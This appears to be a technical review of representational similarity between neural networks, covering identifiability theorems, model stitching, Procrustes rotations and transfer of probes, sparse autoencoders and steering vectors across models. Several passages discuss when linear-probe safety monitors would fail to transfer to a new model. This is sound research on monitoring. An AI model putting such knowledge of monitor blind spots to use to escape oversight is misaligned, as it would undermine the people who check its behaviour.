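The KL divergence between two models' predictions is closely related to the loss that training minimises. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects the two models' final vectors. They take a model whose output vectors all have length ρ, swap the output vectors of some tokens, and move each text's vector along with that of its most likely token.

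A small version has four tokens and two dimensions. Each text should be followed by one of these tokens, and that token's output vector is ρ times the text's vector.

| Word the text calls for | Text's vector in model S | Text's vector in model T |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "dog" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| "car" | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "bus" | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With ρ = 10, both models give the right word a probability of 99.99%. They disagree only about very unlikely words. After a text that calls for "cat", S gives "dog" a probability of about 0.005% and "car" a probability 22,000 times smaller, while T does the reverse. KL divergence weights each disagreement by the word's probability, so it is only 0.0005. It is 0.033 with ρ = 5 and keeps shrinking as ρ grows, but the texts' vectors don't change.

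No linear map turns S's vectors into T's. The "cat" and "car" vectors add up to zero in S, and any linear map would preserve that, but in T they add up to (1, 1). A monitor with a linear probe can tell animals from vehicles in S by adding each vector's two numbers, which gives 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. No straight line separates the two groups in T, so even a new linear probe trained on T would fail.

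Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme pair of models. As they increased ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation never exceeded 0.001. The same construction shows that if every training input has a single correct answer, two models can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss while having unrelated representations.

Real language allows less freedom than this example, because many texts have several good continuations. After "She took her sick", both "cat" and "dog" are plausible. S can give each nearly 50% with a vector halfway between the two. In T the two words lie in opposite directions, so they get equal scores only if the vector's first number is 0, and then neither can get more than 25%. A few such texts in the training data would push T towards a different arrangement. However, vectors with thousands of coordinates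 leave more room for rearrangement than vectors with two, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

In their experiment with real images, classes swapped positions, but the divergence between the models wasn't small. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One training run placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and an average CCA correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. This is evidence that equally good models can differ internally, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

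### Distances that do guarantee similarity

A guarantee requires a measure of closeness that includes disagreements about unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues built one from the logarithms of the probabilities, which differ greatly between S and T. This distance is the largest of several standardised differences, measured across texts and across tokens. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the final vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε.

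The bound is very loose. At Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096, it rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.00012. Even with two dimensions, the CIFAR-10 models weren't close enough for the bound to be useful. In smaller experiments on artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers had closer predictions by this measure and more similar final vectors, so training may make models alike even where the theorem can't guarantee it.

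A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure. The logit distance d is the root mean square difference between two models' full lists of scores, after centring each list on zero. For S and T with ρ = 10, it is about 14, despite the tiny KL divergence. If both models have width m, then

average CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

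where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. The guarantee is therefore poor if some direction hardly affects the scores.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

With 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, so the multiplier is at least 70 million. Even at a KL divergence of 0.01, the bound then allows d² to reach about 700,000, so it doesn't guarantee that the two models have similar representations.

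The follow-up also tests distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Developers use distillation to make smaller models. The most telling test used artificial bird pictures with 33 classes and 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The teacher had learned both the classes and the attributes, but the students copied only its class predictions.

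| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Average CCA correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit distance | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give 3% accuracy. The student trained on KL divergence matched its teacher on the visible task but had lost nearly all the attribute information a linear probe could recover. Part of this may be due to how well each method trains, since the student trained on logit distance also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. These were image models with ten-dimensional final vectors, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the test on language models.

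### Why the theorem cannot establish shared stages

Everything so far concerns the last layer, where one matrix turns the vectors directly into scores. Vectors from earlier layers pass through further layers first, and the proof has no equation for them. Toy models A and B satisfy the theorem's conclusion exactly but carry out their processing steps in different orders.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much the hidden layer can vary without changing the output in a simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same but turns every hidden vector h into Qh. If the network has spare hidden dimensions, it can also carry information that the task doesn't need and cancel it in the next step, so almost any arrangement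 of the hidden vectors is possible. In one example, the hidden vectors of a network that sorts items into a hierarchy form the outline of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues also found conditions that remove most of this freedom. Among networks that solve the task, those with the smallest weights have the same hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights must also have representations that reflect the task, but networks can tolerate noisy inputs or perform well on new data without such representations. Training might therefore favour shared hidden representations for reasons other than the predictions. The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear networks gave consistent results.

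Nelson and colleagues do prove a result for the middle layers of deep networks, under strong assumptions. The later layers must map a middle layer's vectors smoothly and one-to-one to the output, stretching or shrinking small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The vectors must also fill a region without gaps or dents, which the vectors of a finite set of texts cannot literally do. Two models with the same architecture and outputs then match at that layer after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

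c × √(2L + L²) × the region's diameter.

The constant c is about 18.8 in three dimensions and grows with the number of dimensions. If the later layers change distances by up to 1%, the bound permits an error of 2.7 times the diameter, which makes it useless. It limits the error to a tenth of the diameter only if those layers change distances by no more than about 0.0014%. Language models have a further problem because equal predictions fix even the last layer only up to a linear map, which may itself stretch distances.

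Models that met these assumptions could also hardly have distinct processing stages. If the later layers hardly change the distances between texts, the middle layer already arranges texts almost exactly as the output does, so no shift like the one from feature engineering to prediction can happen between them. The theorem also compares the same layer in two models with the same architecture, so it assumes that layers at the same position correspond.

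## Can the layers of one model be joined to those of another?

Identifiability theory gives almost no guarantees for layers before the last. Researchers can test those layers by feeding the output of one model's earlier layers into another model's later layers, which is called stitching. If the combined model still predicts text well, the later layers can use what the earlier ones computed. Stitching models at their middle layers has worked, with some loss of quality, for language models that share a tokenizer. In the main test between Llama and Qwen, the models matched only at the very end, but the test probably could not have detected a match in the middle.

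### How to stitch two models

1. Freeze both models, so that their weights can't change.
2. Choose a layer at which to cut each one, such as layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B.
3. Train a small map that turns the first model's vectors at its cut into vectors for the second model.
4. Run the first model (the source) up to its cut, apply the map to each token's vector, run the remaining layers of the second model (the target) and measure the loss.

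The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies a vector by a matrix M and adds a constant vector c. A more powerful map could itself perform some of the computation that the test is supposed to find in the models.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways to train the map. If h is the source's vector for a token and t is the target's vector for the same token, direct matching chooses M and c to minimize ‖Mh + c − t‖². Task-loss matching instead trains M and c so that the target's remaining layers give the right answer, without using t.

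Stitching began with image networks. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, joining networks trained on different photo collections, as Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues recount in *NinaXander* (2026). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak returned to it in 2021, joining networks that differed in random initialization, width or training objective.

### Two sizes of one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models of the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data. They trained affine maps in both directions by direct matching, and penalized any change to a vector that was mapped across and back. They fixed the layer at which to cut the smaller model, then chose the layer of the larger model with the highest SVCCA score against that layer.

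| Source → target | Source's own loss | Target's own loss | Stitched loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

Guessing evenly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the maps clearly carry a great deal across. But every stitched model does worse than both of its parents, if only just in the case of GPT-2 small to medium. Chen and colleagues describe the results as close to the originals, which is generous for Gemma. Its loss of 2.36 amounts to hesitating between about 11 equally likely tokens, and 3.28 to hesitating between about 27. (This number of tokens, the exponential of the loss, is called perplexity.)

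They then used the maps to move three kinds of tool between models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, each ideally standing for one recognisable feature. To use the small model's autoencoder on the large model, they map the large model's activation into the small model's space, run the autoencoder and map the result back. The maps are affine, so they can be folded into the autoencoder's weights. The share of variance the autoencoder left unexplained rose from 17% to 52% in Pythia, from 11% to 39% in GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% in Gemma.

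Those are poor autoencoders, but they make good starting points. When Chen and colleagues continued training from one in Pythia 160M, it explained about 90% of the variance after 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch. The map took only about 1% as much computation as a full autoencoder run. These figures exclude the small model's autoencoder, which took about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. That is more than half of a full run on the larger model, about 6 × 10¹⁶, so the method saves computation overall only for someone who wants autoencoders for both models anyway.

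Probes are simpler to move, because a linear probe combined with an affine map is another linear probe. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia 70M and moved this way were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia 160M. Probes that read only a few autoencoder features also beat randomly chosen features on most tasks. However, they did badly at identifying programming and human languages until Chen and colleagues retrained them.

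Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, gave mixed results. The researchers computed vectors that make Gemma answer in a given language. In Gemma 2 9B, the model's own German vector worked on 85% of prompts and the vector transferred from the 2B model worked on 83%. For Swedish the figures were 79% and 31%, and for Greek 87% and 4%. The vectors generally transferred better for languages common in web text. For French, the model's own vector worked on only 9% of prompts and the transferred one on 69%, so the model's own vectors were not always a good baseline.

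Chen and colleagues tested which features transfer badly by having another language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. They called a feature structural if it should survive this change, such as one that fires on the last comma of a list, and semantic if it should not, such as one that fires on food. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. This matters because a monitor for dangerous requests has to detect meaning, often a very specific one.

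A few features with known functions kept those functions after the move. Two that affect how widely the model spreads its predictions had the same properties as before. One that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small also switched one off in GPT-2 medium, but it switched another head on too.

### Different families at the last layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps between the final vectors of independently built models. They began with text-embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and others. They trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors and applied it to mapped vectors from another. On four tasks, including sentiment and news-topic classification, this reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points.

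In that test, the map was fitted on texts of the same kind as the task. When Gorbett and Jana fitted it only on Wikipedia and film reviews, accuracy on news topics was 71–86%, compared with 92–93% for classifiers trained on the full data. Accuracy on sorting questions by type was 58–66%, compared with 95–97%. A developer who wants to move a monitor for rare misbehaviour is closer to the situation with Wikipedia and film reviews, because they would have little relevant text for fitting a map.

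They then tried to generate text with 34 pairs of chat models. The source ran all its layers, the map converted its final vector, and the target's output head (its unembedding matrix) produced the next token. Some pairs wrote coherent answers. Two language models rated these successful pairs 3.9–4.7 out of 10. Large models running alone scored 6.5–7.1, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored 4.0.

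Among 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated at 0.898 with the exact token match rate, the share of positions at which two tokenizers produce the same token. One reason may be that the final vector predicts the next token. If the target splits "explosives" into "expl" and "osives" while the source keeps it whole, Gorbett and Jana pair the target's "expl" with the source's "explosives". The target's vector then predicts "osives", while the source's vector predicts the word after "explosives".

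However, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between successful and failed pairs. Among the 11 successful pairs, it is only about 0.4. The listed failures with low token match all have Mistral 7B or one of two Gemma 3 models as the target, so something else about those models could explain the failures. Token match is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why Mistral Nemo scored 4.13 through the head of Qwen2.5-14B while Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.86 through Mistral Nemo's.

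Transfer worked better from strong models to weak ones. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through the head of either Llama 3 8B or Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that scored 22% by itself. In the other direction, Gemma scored 21% through Qwen's head. Much of this asymmetry follows from the design, in which the source does all the reasoning and the target only turns the result into one of four letters.

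All pairs with a source below 4 billion parameters did badly at open-ended writing, even with identical tokenizers. The source model's ability can't fully explain this. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 by itself but 1.18 through Llama 3 8B's head, so the transfer itself must have lost something.

### The zeros in the middle layers

Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps at different depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B and measured MMLU accuracy again:

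| Layers matched (Qwen and Llama) | Qwen → Llama | Llama → Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 28 and 8 of 32 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 and 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 21 and 24 | 0% | 0% |
| 27 and 31 | 67% | 0% |
| 28 and 32 | 70% | 58% |

They conclude that models share the geometry of their outputs but not their internal reasoning. These figures are rough because they come from 100 questions, and the same Llama-to-Qwen map scored 48% in their main test. But sampling noise would not make a working stitch score zero repeatedly.

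The bigger problem is that the test may skip the target model's remaining layers. Gorbett and Jana say that the mapped vector goes through the target's output head, but they don't mention the layers in between. If those layers don't run, the test has the same weakness as the logit lens, and even a perfect map at layer 16 could fail. Guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero means that the models weren't producing answer letters.

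Gorbett and Jana also say that the middle-layer maps fit their training data almost exactly, with an error around 10⁻¹². This figure probably measures how precisely the computer solved the equations. It can't be the error in predicting the vectors, because the map has only about 3,600 to 4,100 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate and 1.55 million examples to fit, so an exact fit would require the two models to be perfect linear copies of each other. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the middle layers match.

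Kotama and colleagues ran a fairer test on a more unusual pair. They joined an instruction-tuned Pythia 6.9B to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model, which carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next instead of attending to all earlier tokens. The two models have the same tokenizer, width and number of layers, and both were first trained on the same text collection. They used one nonlinear adapter, with 1.9% as many parameters as the two models combined, for all 32 layers.

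They also sent Pythia's own vectors straight to its output head, which is the control that the Llama and Qwen test needs. The scores are for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%:

| Pythia layers run first | Then Pythia's output head | Then RWKV's remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8% | 62.2% |
| 9 | 29.7% | 57.3% |
| 17 | 40.6% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 57.5% | 59.6% |

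Pythia's early vectors are nearly useless when fed to Pythia's own output head, but after mapping they work well in another model's middle layers. Failure at the output head is therefore weak evidence against a match. The row for 17 layers is the most informative because each model does about half the processing. Accuracy in that row was 57.5% with either the adapter or a plain affine map.

The stitch still has limits. On their own, RWKV scored 61.8% and Pythia 65.3%. Stitching in the opposite direction, from RWKV to Pythia, scored only 35–43% with affine maps. The adapter had been trained on instructions, and on Wikipedia articles the best stitched model had a perplexity of 45, compared with 11 for RWKV. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered this to 22. Nobody has yet published this kind of test, in which the target's remaining layers are run, for the middle layers of Llama and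 Qwen.

### Why similarity scores predict stitching poorly

Even in a sound test, stitches between Llama and Qwen might work less well than the models' similarity scores suggest, partly because many scores use the average vector of a whole text, while a stitch has to work for every token. Suppose each token's vector has a topic part with variance 1 and a token-specific part with variance 9, and two models share only the topic part. The best linear map between single tokens can then explain only 10% of the variance. Averaging over 50 tokens shrinks the token-specific variance to 9/50, or 0.18, so the shared part now makes up 1/1.18, or 85%, of the variance. This closer match could help a monitor that averages over a prompt, but not one that looks for a single suspicious sentence.

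Different tokenizers make single tokens even harder to compare, while an average over a text hardly depends on where the tokens begin and end. But tokenizer differences can't explain the zeros between Llama and Qwen, because their token match rate is 92.5% and the same pairs of tokens gave working maps at the last layer.

Similarity scores and stitching also measure different properties. Neighbour scores can be high when no linear map exists, and a stitch can still work despite stretching that lowers CKA. In Kotama and colleagues' pair, the average CKA between layers with the same number was only 0.05, yet affine maps predicted about half the variance of the other model's vectors on new text. A few very large coordinates could dominate CKA and hide a good match in the rest. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that a measure of this kind can give an upper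 bound on a stitch's error, but this doesn't imply that stitching will fail when the score is low.

A stitched model can fail even when the map between the layers is accurate. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped vectors from Pythia 160M into Pythia 410M, two thirds of the way through both models. The map explained 88% of the variance, and the mapped vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones. Replacing the larger model's vectors with the mapped ones reduced its accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions from 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the length of the mapped vectors raised accuracy only to 0.8%, and vectors from the wrong prompt did about as badly. Putting the model's own vectors back in changed nothing, so the replacement procedure didn't cause the drop.

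The remaining 12% of the variance can matter more than the other 88%, because later layers may rely on directions in which the vectors vary little. Chen and colleagues' Pythia stitch worked better, but Zhang and Xin's experiment differed in several ways. They scaled the vectors to a standard length before fitting the map, and they scored whole answers from a model that rarely answered correctly even before stitching.

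### What a working stitch proves

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together image networks with nothing relevant in common. They trained one network to name the colour of a plain square and another to read handwritten digits in black and white. They then assigned each colour a digit and trained a map from the first network to the second by task loss. The combined network gave the right digit 100% of the time, although its input contained no digits. They also stitched a network trained on ordinary photographs into one trained on recordings of birdsong, and the combination sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy. Even random noise worked, if each class had its own cluster.

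If a network puts the inputs of each class close to one point, ten classes give ten points. Unless these points lie in an unusually small subspace, an affine map can move them to any ten positions, including those where the target network puts its own classes. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added noise and the clusters began to overlap. They also warn that a failed stitch proves little, since training may not have found a good map.

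The trick is even easier with two classes, because an affine map can move any two distinct points onto any other two. If a developer trained a map so that an old monitor could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in a new model, success would show only that the new model separates them too. Low loss on ordinary text is much harder to get by the same trick, because the target model needs a usable vector in a huge variety of contexts.

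Task-loss matching is prone to these shortcuts. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested it by stitching image networks to themselves. A similarity measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Direct matching always did, but task-loss matching did so for only 64% of layers in one type of network and 24% in small vision transformers. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the trained map creates vectors that the target network would never produce itself but that happen to lead to the right answers.

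Direct matching did worse between separately trained vision transformers. It picked the layer at the same position 25% of the time when judged by distance and 12% when judged by accuracy. Guessing among 12 layers would give 8%. Kotama and colleagues found something similar in language models, where linear maps explained 62–94% of the variance for almost every pair of layers, but the layer with the same number was the best match for only 3 of 32. They measured the variance explained on the same data they had used to fit the maps, which can inflate the scores, but pure noise would have scored only about 18%. So being able to stitch two layers together is poor evidence that they are at the same stage.

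Part of the reason may be that every layer's vector still carries information about the current token, which both models receive. Kotama and colleagues can't separate shared meaning from shared vocabulary, position or grammar. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. In a language model, that would show roughly how well a map can do with little more than the tokens' identities.

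*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls task-loss matching too "forgiving" and direct matching too "penalizing". Direct matching counts every error at the cut equally, whether or not later layers are sensitive to it. The paper proposes training the stitched model to imitate the target's internal vectors at the layers after the cut.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) successfully used a related method on large image models. Their two main models were Meta's DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Google's SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text. Direct matching at an early layer left only a tiny error there, but a much larger one by the final layer. They therefore trained the map, a small nonlinear network, to reproduce the target's final vectors, and then fine-tuned it on the task.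 When they cut the models at layer 2 of 24, this method reached 52% accuracy on satellite photographs, compared with 25% for training on task loss alone.

Mai and colleagues also checked whether the extra trainable layer explained the results, by inserting the same layer into each model on its own. At layer 22, DINOv2 scored 69.9% and SigLIP 2 scored 68.9% with the extra layer, while DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP 2 scored 71.8%. They take this as a sign that the two models have complementary strengths. If so, the gain is evidence that the models differ, because stitching together two models with exactly the same information should add nothing.

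## How much of the difference between two models is a change of coordinates?

Most of the stitching experiments used affine maps, which can stretch vectors as well as rotate them. A rotation or reflection changes only the coordinates and preserves every length, distance and angle. If a rotation fitted on some texts also maps one model's vectors for new texts onto the other's, the two models have more in common than a working affine map would show. Rotations work well between copies of one small model. Between families, they work best at the last layer, and the middle layers seem to need at least a general linear map.

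### Finding the best rotation

Let X and Y again be the centred tables of two models' vectors for the same n texts, for now with equal widths. The orthogonal Procrustes problem, which also underlies the Procrustes distance, is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²,

the sum of the squared differences. A matrix R is a rotation or reflection exactly when RᵀR = I, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Schönemann published the solution in 1966:

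1. Expand the sum into ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM), where M = XᵀY and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes tr(RᵀM) as large as possible.
2. Write M as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal, none of them negative.
3. Then tr(RᵀM) = σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀRᵀU.
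4. Z is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z = I, which gives R = UVᵀ.

Here is an example with four texts and two dimensions:

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The matrix M has the rows (0, 12) and (−2, 0). In its singular value decomposition, U is I, the singular values are 12 and 2, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R therefore equals Vᵀ, a quarter turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Texts 3 and 4 now match exactly, and texts 1 and 2 each miss by 1. The squared error is 2 out of a total squared length of 20 in model 2, so the rotation accounts for 90% of that total. A general linear map could match all four texts by also stretching one direction by 50%.

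*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) applies this method inside a single model, centring the activations for each language and then rotating them towards those for English. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal widths and paired examples among the method's requirements. Paired examples are easy to get for two language models, since both can be run on the same texts. If the widths differ, as with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, a researcher could add 512 zeros to each of Qwen's vectors, or keep only an equal number of high-variance directions from each model. The second option could discard a low-variance direction that a monitor relies on.

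### What a good fit proves

A close fit with a rotation is stronger evidence that two models are similar than a close fit with an affine map, mainly because a rotation can fit fewer datasets. It still has many adjustable parameters, about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 16.8 million for an affine map. With 200 texts, a linear map can generally send one model's vectors exactly to any 200 targets, including the other model's vectors in the wrong order. A rotation can do this only if the lengths and angles already match. Nonlinear maps can fit even more datasets, and *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) avoids them because a flexible enough function can force two models into alignment.

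But a rotation can overfit too. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular to each other, so two sets of 200 such vectors, all of equal length, have nearly the same lengths and angles. A rotation can then map one set almost exactly onto the other, even if the sets are unrelated. So the rotation has to work on examples that weren't used to fit it, and do better on them than a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

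### Copies of one design

If two models had the same coordinates, no rotation would be needed. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models from six families, matching each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another and then measuring the correlation on new sentences. The correlation between Pythia 160M and the other models averaged 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's coordinates. The drop appeared in every pair, so the coordinates are not completely arbitrary, but the effect is far too small for a monitor to rely on. Even two copies of Pythia 160M trained from different random starts reached a correlation of only 0.30.

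McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different random starts. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. With a rotation fitted on a single batch of activations, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on the copy it was trained on. Nelson and colleagues also found that the best rotation with rescaling did almost as well as the best linear map between two copies of Pythia 160M. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites a similar result by Csiszárik and colleagues for the later layers of image networks.

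McCann's fitted rotations looked completely random, which should leave corresponding directions in two copies of the model almost perpendicular. Yet the directions in separately trained autoencoders matched across copies with an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 before any rotation was applied. McCann explains this by saying that only the autoencoder's input half reads from a rotated frame, but both halves work in the same model's coordinates, so a rotation should affect both. The study is one independent researcher's work on a very small model, and this discrepancy needs to be explained before anyone relies on the exact figures.

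### Models trained on different languages

Copies of one model also share their training text. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, avoided this by using models that were each trained on a single language. Their main models, from the Goldfish family, have the same architecture, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, but different vocabularies and training text. In samples of the non-English training text for the nine main languages, at most 0.1% of lines were in English.

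The researchers gave each pair of models about 5,000 sentences and their translations, fitted maps on 80% of them and tested the maps on the rest. They scored each map by how often the mapped vector's nearest neighbour was the right translation, and by its squared error. These are averages over 36 language pairs at the last layer:

| Map | Right translation found | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
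| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small nonlinear network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The rotation was best at finding translations, although the affine map had a much lower error. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the affine map reduces its error by stretching some directions, which distorts the angles that the search for a translation depends on. The lower error doesn't prove that the models differ by a stretch, because an affine map can also reduce its error by pulling uncertain predictions towards the average, which a rotation can't do.

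Finding the right translation is also an easier test than it looks, because the right vector only has to be closer than the other candidates. At layer 8, where the search worked best for several pairs, the error left after rotation was 79–93% as long as the target vectors (62–86% in squared length). Most of this error lay outside the 50 directions in which the target model's vectors varied most. Zhou and colleagues argue that the error may be harmless if the model doesn't use those directions, but Zhang and Xin's failed stitch is a reason not to assume that.

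They therefore tested whether rotated vectors work inside another model. The English model read "The capital of France is", and the German model read the same sentence in German about another country, such as Japan. At the country's name, the researchers replaced the German model's vector with the rotated English one, from a chosen layer through the last. They counted a success if this raised the probability of "Paris". They used the rotations already fitted on whole sentences, without adjusting them for single words or for this task.

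With 870 pairs of countries for each of five target languages, the success rate was 66–85%. There were three main comparisons:

- Vectors from the target model's own reading of the other country's prompt succeeded 76–98% of the time, which is roughly the most a transfer could achieve.
- English vectors without the rotation succeeded less than half the time.
- Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English model's succeeded about half the time.

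An affine map did worse than the rotation. It produced such long vectors that the probabilities of both capitals rose, and the wrong capital's probability often rose more.

These controls show that the rotation carries information about the country, since neither an arbitrary disturbance nor the raw English vector had the same effect. They don't include a rotation fitted on mismatched sentences, which would be the closest comparison. The measure is also lenient, because the intervention counts as a success if "Paris" becomes more likely, even if "Tokyo" stays far ahead. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction. The researchers also picked the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the English-to-German rate was 80% instead of 85%.

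The same rotations also beat random vectors on six other kinds of fact, though three of those tests were too small to be conclusive. For a country's continent, the rates were 53% with the rotation, 5% with random vectors and 88% within the German model.

All the models in the rotation tests had the same architecture, and the researchers matched each layer only with the same-numbered layer in the other model. They did not fit rotations between the English Goldfish model and Pythia 160M, which has the same width and depth but a different training recipe. CKA between those two models was high at the first and last layers and lower in between.

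### Five architectures

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations across model families, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia 1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-1B and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model that, like RWKV, has no attention. They reduced each model's vectors to 100 directions, rotated all five sets towards their common average, recomputed the average and repeated the process until the average stopped changing. This method, generalized Procrustes analysis, does not use any one model as the reference for the others.

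The test of this result was to take one model's vector for a new text and pick out another model's vector for the same text from 32 candidates. Guessing would succeed 3% of the time.

| Depth | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 25–75% | 26–40% | 56–67% |
| Last layer | 91–93% | 82–85% |

Gabriel and colleagues wrote two sets of 200 short texts, and each fit used only 128 of them. A linear map between two of these models has up to 4.2 million parameters, so it may have done worse at the last layer simply because it overfitted.

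The rotation's failure in the middle layers is harder to attribute to sample size, but it may also exaggerate how much the models differ. In the four transformers, two directions held 98–99.8% of the variance there, likely because the researchers included the first token's very long vector in each text's average. Unlike a linear map, a rotation cannot shrink these directions. Repeating the test without the first token would show how much of the gap that vector explains.

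The fit also depends on the kinds of text used. A last-layer rotation fitted on ordinary prose also worked for commands and lists, with 90% accuracy when there were ten candidates, but accuracy was only 30% for mathematical expressions. In a separate comparison, adding code and foreign-language texts to the fit raised accuracy on new texts of those kinds from 45% to 84%. A developer moving a monitor for cyberattacks would therefore need to include code in the fitting texts.

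### Truth-reading heads

A rotation might also reveal a match between the parts of two models that serve the same function. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each attention head to tell truthful answers from made-up ones, given a passage or picture that contained the facts. They called the probe's accuracy the head's "Truth Score" and compared models by correlating the scores of heads in the same positions.

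Within a family, the pattern hardly changes. Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had correlations of 0.77–0.98 with versions of themselves extended to handle images. The correlations between Vicuna and its descendants were still 0.51–0.64 when the two models were given different data. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.10.

Choi and colleagues then fitted one rotation from all of Vicuna's probes to all of Mistral's. They ran the rotated probes on Mistral and correlated their accuracy with that of Mistral's own probes. The correlation rose to 0.31. They conclude that the weak match between families is largely due to different coordinates.

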